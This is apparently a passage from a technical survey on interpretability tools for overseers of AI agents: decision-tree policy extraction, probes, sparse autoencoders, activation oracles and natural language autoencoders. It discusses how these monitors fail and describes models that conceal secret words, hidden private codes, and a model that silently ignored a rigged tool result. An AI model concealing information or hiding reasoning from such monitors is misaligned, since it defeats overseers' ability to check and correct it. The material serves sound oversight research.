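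Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAgger into an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the network and record each state it visits and the action it chooses there.
2. Draw a training sample from the record, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree, record the states that the tree visits, and label each one with the action the network would have chosen.
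5. Add these examples to the record and go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in testing.

In step 2, each state $s$ gets the weight

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from $s$ onwards when the network chooses every action, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the network. Suppose the warehouse robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery. In front of the shut door, the worst action is to drive on, which wrecks the robot and reduces the total from 10 to 0, so the weight is 10. At an open crossing, the worst action is a detour that reduces the total by 1, so the weight is 1. If both states are equally common in the record, the door appears in the sample ten times as often as the crossing, and the tree uses more of its limited number of questions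 to choose the right action at the door.

The weighting made the trees much smaller. A perfect score at the video game Pong took 769 nodes (questions and endpoints together) with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property verified for the tree |
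|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the state can change before the action does, at five states |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps, under simplified physics |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

These results date from 2018 and cover small tasks. The Pong tree also had easier input than the network, because it received positions and speeds instead of pixels. But the tree was much faster to check, taking just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. On a network trained for the same game, a leading verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

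A balanced tree with 769 nodes needs about nine questions for each decision, so a patient person could trace a single action. Reading the whole tree would be much harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot do the computation in a deep tree themselves, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action.

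### Programs instead of trees

Trees of this kind represent smooth relationships badly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a network that balanced a pole on a cart with finely graded forces. The tree trained to imitate it could apply only a few fixed levels of force, so it jerked the cart rapidly back and forth where the network made small corrections.

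A program can do arithmetic, so it can express "push in proportion to the pole's angle" in one line. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for such programs. A person first supplies a sketch that restricts the program's form. The search then makes small changes to a candidate program and keeps the version whose actions are closest to the network's. Like VIPER, it runs the current candidate and adds the situations that arise to those used for the comparison. This is useful because an unfinished steering program may, for example, drive a car into a wall. The network never does this, so its runs contain no examples of how to avoid the crash.

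*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the resulting programs as weaker than the networks but satisfactory, and easier to interpret. Bastani and colleagues, however, note that networks outperformed the programs even at balancing a pole. Later searches did better on a similar problem. In *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022), simple programs for swinging up a pendulum performed almost as well as the original policies. Programs can also become too large for people to read easily, so *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its scheduling programs to a depth of four, even though its theorem implies that deeper programs make stronger policies.

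### Trees for a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) applied the tree approach to simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They recorded 100,000 decisions and fitted a tree for each drone. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 questions and matched its network on 97.9% of decisions in a separate test set.

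This agreement depended on the tree's inputs. It was only 78.2% with the drones' raw observations. The rest came from 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of other drones in range.

Farooq and Iqbal then converted the trees into the input language of PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five about safety. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. One requirement they failed was to capture all three targets in at least half of the runs; the figure was 43.8%. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look at extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to decisions with a risk of collision, since they do not expect anyone to read 1,800 questions.

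### Why agreement per decision misleads

A figure such as 97.9% describes single decisions, but an agent makes many decisions in a row. If a tree agrees with the network on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it matches the network throughout a run of 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

About 63 runs in 100 would therefore contain at least one action that the network would not have taken. By the same calculation, the probability of matching the network throughout a 200-step run for a single drone is $0.979^{200} \approx 0.014$. To match the network throughout 95% of 100-step runs, a tree would have to agree with it on about 99.95% of steps.

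Errors are rarely independent in practice. They often cluster in difficult situations, so more runs may be error-free than the formula predicts. But a single error can also lead the tree into situations where it makes many more, so a run with one error may end up failing badly.

Some errors also matter more than others. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example that works like a corridor with two prizes. The larger prize is behind a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network goes left and through the door. One copy goes left but misses the door, so it wins nothing despite differing from the network in a single decision. Another copy always goes right and wins nearly as much as the network, though it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

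In real tests, too, a simple imitator's agreement with the network can be a poor guide to its score. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports an imitator for Ms. Pac-Man that agreed with the network on 82.9% of decisions but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than the network. That tree may play well, but it is a poor translation of the network. Overseers need to know the agreement rate if they want to understand the network, and the score if they plan to run the tree instead.

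### What a proof about the tree proves about the agent

When Bastani and colleagues first checked their tree for the toy version of Pong, the verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Either adding a rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer was enough for the program to prove that the tree never loses.

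The original network did not have this flaw, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. An inspector who treated the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly reported that the network had the flaw. After the repair, the inspector would have reported a guarantee that nobody had established for the network.

The guarantee does apply to the agent if the agent runs the tree. Otherwise, someone has to limit how much difference the disagreements can make. The simplest such limit starts from the fact that the tree and the network pass through the same states until they first disagree. If the network crashes in a run where the tree would not, they must have disagreed at some point in that run. With $H$ steps in a run and a disagreement rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, this gives

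$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

For the drones, $H\varepsilon = 200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Given the trees' collision rate of 0.3%, the limit would show that the networks' rate is at most 1% only if the trees and networks disagreed on no more than $0.007/200 = 0.0035\%$ of steps.

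Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran 10,000 simulations with the original networks. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of runs, close to the 0.3% for the trees, and captured all three targets in 48.2%, compared with 43.8% for the trees. The collision rates were probably similar because only 7% of the disagreements happened when another drone was close enough for a collision to be likely. Most happened when a drone had at least three others in communication range.

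This is good evidence that the networks rarely collide under the simulated conditions, but it comes from the simulation rather than the proof. For the properties that Farooq and Iqbal simulated, the trees add little to what an overseer would know about the networks.

Even a proof about the tree depends on a model of the world. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and replaced the others with statistical estimates of their behaviour. They do not claim that these estimates err on the safe side. They also assumed that the drones start in random positions, so the results may not hold for drones that start close together.

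If the world is small enough, a model checker can use the network's own decisions, so an inspector does not need a copy. The warehouse robot, for example, has $8 \times 1{,}048{,}576 = 8{,}388{,}608$ combinations of bay and features, and a computer can run a small network on every one. Farooq and Iqbal mention tools that work this way, including COOL-MC, but these handle only single agents.

### Inspecting a copy or replacing the network

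If the copy is good enough, an overseer could deploy it and discard the network. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this kind of choice, about high-stakes decisions in general. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, its user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10%. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. A deployed tree avoids unfaithful explanations because the agent follows the same rules that the inspector reads.

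Exact conversion partly answers her first argument. A tree can match a network on every input without making the network redundant, because the network may be far more compact and the tree may suit an inspector's questions better. But exact conversion helps only when the tree is small enough to use, as in the example with squares.

How well extracted policies perform depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 simpler policies, including linear formulas, trees and smaller networks, to imitate neural networks. The simpler policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks. They fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games, though more readable policies did not always perform worse. No type of policy offered the best compromise between performance and readability on every task. For half-cheetah, VIPER's tree scored only 4% lower than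 the network but had 9,757 nodes.

A tree of that size is also a reason to doubt that some kinds of model are inherently interpretable. Kohler and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. They estimate the effort of following one decision from the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy from its size when written out as a plain program. Trees often choose actions quickly but make long programs.

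Even when a tree will replace the network, the network has to be trained first, because good trees are hard to train directly. In the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that learns a tree policy without imitating a network. That method scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, whereas VIPER's tree scored 200.

A tree meant to replace the network can also deliberately differ from it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify an extracted tree one edit at a time, rerun it after each edit, and keep the edit only if a test shows that the tree does not perform appreciably worse. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) presents a method that turns a network's decisions into an ordered list of logical rules, then edits them whenever a calculation confirms that the change increases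 the reward. These edits can improve the agent, but each one that changes an action makes the rules a less accurate account of the original network.

Both uses require inputs that people can name, such as the drones' distances or the positions and speeds in Pong. An agent built on a language model receives text, so an inspector would first need to find nameable features inside the network, which methods such as sparse autoencoders try to do.

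## Breaking neural activations into labelled features

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each of the model's layers computes an activation made up of thousands of numbers. The simplest translators for activations can report only concepts from a fixed list.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* answers one question that an inspector has chosen, such as "is the door shut?" It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds the results to a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

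$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose the activation is $(2, -1, 0.5)$, the weights are $(1.5, 0.5, -1)$ and the constant is −1. The total is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 1 = 1$, so the probe gives a 73% chance that the door is shut. To find the weights, the inspector collects activations from situations where they already know whether the door is shut, and a program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit those known answers.

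Google uses probes to detect requests to its language model Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its scores for different tokens. A plain probe that averaged them missed 14% of attack requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, because a few high scores barely change the average of a long prompt. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

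Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks, but 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the disguised attacks when the researchers asked it directly whether each prompt was an attack. On a combined measure that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

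### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a set of *directions* from a large collection of activations, without the question or labelled examples that a probe requires. Each direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation, and the autoencoder rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions. Researchers use patterns rather than single units because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, by giving each concept its own direction.

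The autoencoder first calculates a weight $z_j$ for each direction $d_j$ and sets most of the weights to zero. Then it adds up the weighted directions, usually with a constant, to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises large weights, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

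Suppose a robot's activation is $(3.1, 3.9)$, and the autoencoder has learned the directions $(1, 0)$ for "door shut", $(0, 1)$ for "battery low" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "holding the parcel". With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no constant, two of the possible sums are:

| Sum | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × "door shut" + 3.9 × "battery low" | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
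| 5 × "holding the parcel" | (3.0, 4.0) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The second sum has the lower total, so training favours it even though the first is exact. Training an autoencoder therefore trades some accuracy for a shorter description.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers. Each took about 12 hours to train on one processor. Early work in 2023 found directions in small language models that responded to DNA sequences and legal language, and researchers soon applied the method to much larger models.

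The directions initially have no labels. A language model usually generates a short label for each direction from the passages that give it the highest weights. Each of these directions is called a *feature*, whether or not it has a label. The labels can mislead an inspector if the weighted sum of the directions does not reproduce the activation, or if a label does not describe its direction.

### What the sum leaves out

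The standard measure of reconstruction error is *explained variance*:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation. But a small remainder can affect behaviour. In the robot example, the remainder is $(0.1, -0.1)$, less than 0.1% of the activation's squared length. Suppose the next layer opens the gripper if the second number exceeds the first by at least 0.9. The difference is 0.8 in the original activation and 1.0 in the reconstruction, so only the reconstruction makes the robot drop the parcel.

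Evaluators therefore also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. *Loss recovered* is 1 if the predictions are as good as before, and 0 if they are as bad as with the activation set to zero. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), loss recovered was about 0.94 to 0.98. The autoencoders used about 1,100 to 2,000 active directions per activation, far too many for a person to read for each token.

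### Replacement models

Researchers can also replace parts of the network itself with readable features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a block of the network instead of reproducing an activation. Replacing those blocks with its predictions throughout the network gives a *replacement model*. The Dallas and Sacramento experiment described earlier used this method.

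The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the replacement might match more often on easier text. The replacement's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for a 30-million-feature replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results date from March 2025, and both models are old by current standards.

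Errors also build up, because each layer of the replacement receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back at every layer as an *error node*, so that the output matches the original exactly. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features work as the original network does. To test whether they do, the researchers changed features and compared the effects in the two models. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

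Error nodes have no labels and can hide the whole explanation of what a model did. Haiku refused a garbled request for malware, but the researchers could not trace why because almost everything active on the garbled words was an error node.

The method also does not explain *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model takes information from. Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, but the features showed only that "B" came from the token after "(B)", not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

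### What the labels get wrong

Evaluators measure labelling error much as the 2023 neuron study did, by testing how well the label alone predicts when a direction will be active. Korznikov and colleagues did this for 200 directions from each autoencoder. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 passages. The researchers then gave a separate copy of the model the label and 100 passages, half of which activated the direction, and had it predict which ones did. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and predictions from a fully trained autoencoder's labels were right 90% of the time.

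That score can be high even when a rare feature's label is seriously misleading. Suppose a direction is active in one passage in 1,000, and predictions from its label are right 90% of the time whether or not it is active. Among 100,000 passages, the label fits 90 of the 100 where the direction is active, but also 9,990 of the others. The direction is therefore inactive in 99% of the passages that fit its label, and an inspector who used the direction to detect the labelled concept would miss nearly every case.

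Average label scores over many features can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which a few unreadable directions carry all the information, but the average score would still be excellent because most directions each stand for one particular pair of words and are easy to label. They recommend giving more weight to directions that are active more often.

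Ameisen and colleagues found labelling mistakes even in simple addition, where they could test every pair of numbers up to 99. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" must mean something narrower than its label.

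An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without its features having good labels. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders that recovered about 97% of the loss had label scores of only about 0.67 out of 1. According to the paper, autoencoders can also perform similarly without learning the same features, so a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

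### A practical test in 2025

In 2025, Smith and colleagues published the best-known negative results for sparse autoencoders. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in prompts to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They then tested the probes on 3,850 other examples, which included tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards that weren't in the training set. They expected probes that used only a few autoencoder features to handle the new tricks better, because they might ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

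Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the full activation did better, scoring 0.999, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes on a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it well but did worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, its score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on the new ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for the task, though tests on familiar prompts barely showed this.

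*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a conference the same year, similarly found that autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual data sets, but that adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments do not test how well an autoencoder breaks down activations. He said even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The DeepMind team replied that a useful tool should find harmful intent, and that a large gap counts against autoencoders whether they missed the concept or the model never had it. The team's argument is stronger for an overseer with a specific question, because the team could answer such a question with a probe but not with the features.

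Autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data that they had not looked for. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless data set contained questions. A probe would have used this difference without revealing it. However, other researchers found similar flaws by reading the text that a linear probe scored highest.

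### Information that is present and information that is used

The probe's success shows that the model's activations contain information about harmful intent, but not that the model uses it. This distinction doesn't matter for a filter on users' requests, but it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to know why an agent acts as it does. A probe might read the battery level perfectly from a warehouse robot's activations even if every later layer gives that information a weight of zero. An overseer who concluded from this that the robot would turn back when its battery ran low would be wrong.

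An intervention test can settle this if the inspector changes the activation along the right direction, which may not be the direction that is best for reading the fact.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that contain the same random noise $n$, and the first also stores the door's state as +1 for shut or −1 for open. The activation is $(1+n, n)$ when the door is shut and $(-1+n, n)$ when it is open. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the noise. Subtracting $(1, -1)$ from a shut-door activation is the smallest change that switches the probe's reading from +1 to −1, and it gives $(n, n+1)$. This moves the first number only halfway to its open-door value and changes the second, which has nothing to do with the door. If the inspector instead subtracts $(2, 0)$, the difference between the average activations for the two states, the result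 is exactly an open-door activation.

This may explain a finding, not peer-reviewed, from another commenter on the DeepMind results. Probes classified well, but their directions did not work for changing a model's behaviour, while the difference between averages worked for both tasks. A failed intervention along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

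Inspectors can also change features. *circuit-tracer*, a public program, lets them set a transcoder's features to any value and see how the output changes. A common test for autoencoders starts from a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score measures both whether the intended change occurs and whether other facts stay the same.

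### Nearly random features with good scores

Passing such tests does not prove that an autoencoder has found the concepts a network uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations that they built from 3,200 known, random directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest weights for every activation, found 43%.

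Nearly all the directions found were among the most common. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to detect something rare, such as an agent considering sabotage, because missing a rare concept barely affects the average reconstruction error.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on real activations from language models while holding some of their parts at or near random values. The best of these restricted versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

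| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without side effects | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version that generally did best, the directions started out random and training could change them, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. With 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is at nearly a right angle to almost everything, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and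 0.62. This hardly affected how well a single feature could detect a concept, probably because some of the tens of thousands of random directions will match a given concept by chance.

These results count more against the tests than against autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues present them that way. An inspector can use the restricted versions as a control and count only an autoencoder's improvement over them.

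### When a fixed vocabulary is the better choice

A linear probe is a good choice when the overseer knows the question in advance and needs an answer for every token. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) calculate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Checking the same token with a separate 4-billion-parameter model would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

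In a trial on Anthropic's real traffic, a probe checked every conversation and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more computing power. The combined system used about one fortieth of the computing power of an earlier system that ran a large classifier on every conversation.

Sparse autoencoders take more computation because they compare each activation with every direction in the dictionary. For the autoencoders with 73,728 directions, this takes about 340 million operations per token for one layer. That is less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the 2-billion-parameter model they were built for, but it doesn't include training and labelling.

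A fixed vocabulary also limits fabrication. A probe for "door shut" can give a wrong probability, but it cannot output a false explanation of why the robot shut the door. An inspector can measure the probe's error rate by testing it on labelled examples.

If the dictionary lacks a feature, the translation can omit that feature and report a false one in its place. Suppose a robot represents "person in the aisle" by the direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, but the dictionary contains only $(1, 0, 0)$ for "door shut" and $(0, 1, 0)$ for "battery low". When the robot detects a person, its activation might be $(3, 0, 4)$. The closest weighted sum of dictionary directions is 3 × "door shut", so the inspector reads that a door is shut, which may be false, and learns nothing about the person.

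The remainder, $(0, 0, 4)$, contains 64% of the activation's squared length. An inspector can measure the remainder without being able to read it, and an unusually large one can indicate that the dictionary lacks a concept. The inspector could then send that activation to a translator with an open vocabulary, such as a natural language autoencoder, although this takes more compute and the resulting description can contain more fabricated content.

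## Describing neural activations in free text

The dictionary in the last example had no feature for a person in the aisle, but a verbalizer could still write "someone is standing in the aisle". It could also write this when the aisle is empty, so the inspector could not tell from the sentence alone whether anyone was there.

A language model turns every token into a vector before processing it, so it can also take an activation as input. Researchers can replace one of those vectors with an activation, or add the activation to it, and have the model generate text. Without further training, the text is often nonsense. Training requires a way to score the text. The two main designs are *activation oracles*, which are scored on questions with known answers, and *natural language autoencoders*, which are scored on how well the original activation can be reconstructed from the text.

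### Activation oracles

To question an activation oracle, an inspector runs the inspected model on some text and records its activations at one layer. The inspector then writes a prompt that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is the door shut?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scale each activation $v$ to the length of the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder and add the two:

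$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If $h$ is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5. An activation of $(0, 20)$ scaled to the same length becomes $(0, 5)$, and adding it to $h$ gives $(3, 9)$. Scaling gives activations from different layers a suitable strength, but it also discards their original lengths, so the oracle's descriptions cannot include anything that only the length encodes.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples from three tasks:

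- Answering questions about an assistant's instructions. For example, the activations come from a conversation in which the assistant has to talk like a pirate, and the question is about its tone.
- Answering yes/no questions from seven existing data sets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

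The third task needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply examples. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters. For a model with 70 billion, it took 90 hours on a newer type of processor.

The oracles also had some success with models that were concealing information, unlike the models in these examples. In one test, 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word was absent from the prompt and from the text used to train the copies. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a model followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of its prompt, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On two of the three tests with secrets, the oracle also did better than the best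 method that didn't use activations, which was to write the beginning of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it.

An oracle can also describe the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave the same harmless prompt to an ordinary model and to a copy trained to give risky financial advice, then subtracted one activation from the other. From the oracle's description of the difference, an auditing program could usually identify finance as the subject of the copy's training. An existing method did equally well, but it needed about 100 tuning runs for each model.

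An overseer would still find these answers hard to use. The oracle was wrong about the secret word almost four times in five, and because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty, it frequently answered when it had little evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report similar problems with oracles they trained. Simple rewording of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. Others, after long training on reproducing earlier text, reproduced that text instead of answering the question. The researchers think their single narrow set of questions probably made these problems worse.

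A question also gives the oracle a hint. If an inspector asks whether the robot has noticed a person in the aisle, the oracle, which is a language model, can produce a plausible "yes" without finding anything in the activation. A description that mentions the person unprompted is better evidence that the activation contains this information.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

Questions with known answers are mostly questions about the text that the model was reading, because researchers can check those. A natural language autoencoder does not need known answers. It pairs a verbalizer with a *reconstructor*, which has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the inspected model, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under inspection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, train them as follows:

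1. Run the inspected model on a large collection of text and record its activations at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through. Scale every activation to length 1.
2. Cut some texts off at random points. For each one, ask another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, what a model that had read this far would be thinking about.
3. Train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This is the *warm start*.
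4. Let the verbalizer describe new activations, and let the reconstructor turn each description into a vector.
5. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty if its writing drifts too far from the style of the warm start.
6. Adjust the reconstructor so that its vectors come closer to the originals, and return to step 4.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the vector that the reconstructor $AR$ produces from the description $z$:

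$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 1 minus the loss divided by the variance, the same measure as the explained variance used for sparse autoencoders. If the loss is 0.24 and the activations have a variance of 0.80 around their average, the FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.80 = 0.70$. This is less accurate than it may sound, because a squared distance of 0.24 between two vectors of length 1 means that the cosine of the angle between them is $1 - 0.24/2 = 0.88$. The reconstruction therefore points about 28 degrees away from the original.

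The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

Nothing in the loss requires a description to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, the FVE sometimes rose while the text turned into gibberish. Even readable text could contain a private code, like the hidden dots in CycleGAN's maps. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

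The descriptions also became more informative during training, according to five tests in which the researchers knew what the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder. This autoencoder had a lower FVE than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests, so an inspector should not use FVE to rank autoencoders for different models.

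### Accurate themes and invented details

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example of a description that contains a fabrication. The inspected model was about to write the second line of a poem about a rabbit and a carrot. The description correctly mentioned humorous verse and a rabbit, but it also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

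Free-text descriptions of activations often make false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out every checkable claim about the input from the descriptions and compare it with the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, the description of a text on Korean historical records correctly gave the subject but also named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

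The researchers read the activations at the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims appearing at several of them were more likely to be true. They therefore advise inspectors to look for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

This approach helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained the association. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

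In another case, a user asked the model to calculate a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure. A separate analysis supported this by finding that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned anything.

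An inspector who asked an oracle only the obvious questions could have missed both explanations. But other evidence established that each explanation was right.

### Changing a description to change the model

A reconstructor turns text into activations, so an inspector can use it for an intervention test. The opening line of the poem ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results:

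$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}).$$

They then added this difference to the model's activation at the end of the line, scaled to a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's length. Using the difference removes any error the two reconstructions share, which matters when each may be off by 20 or 30 degrees.

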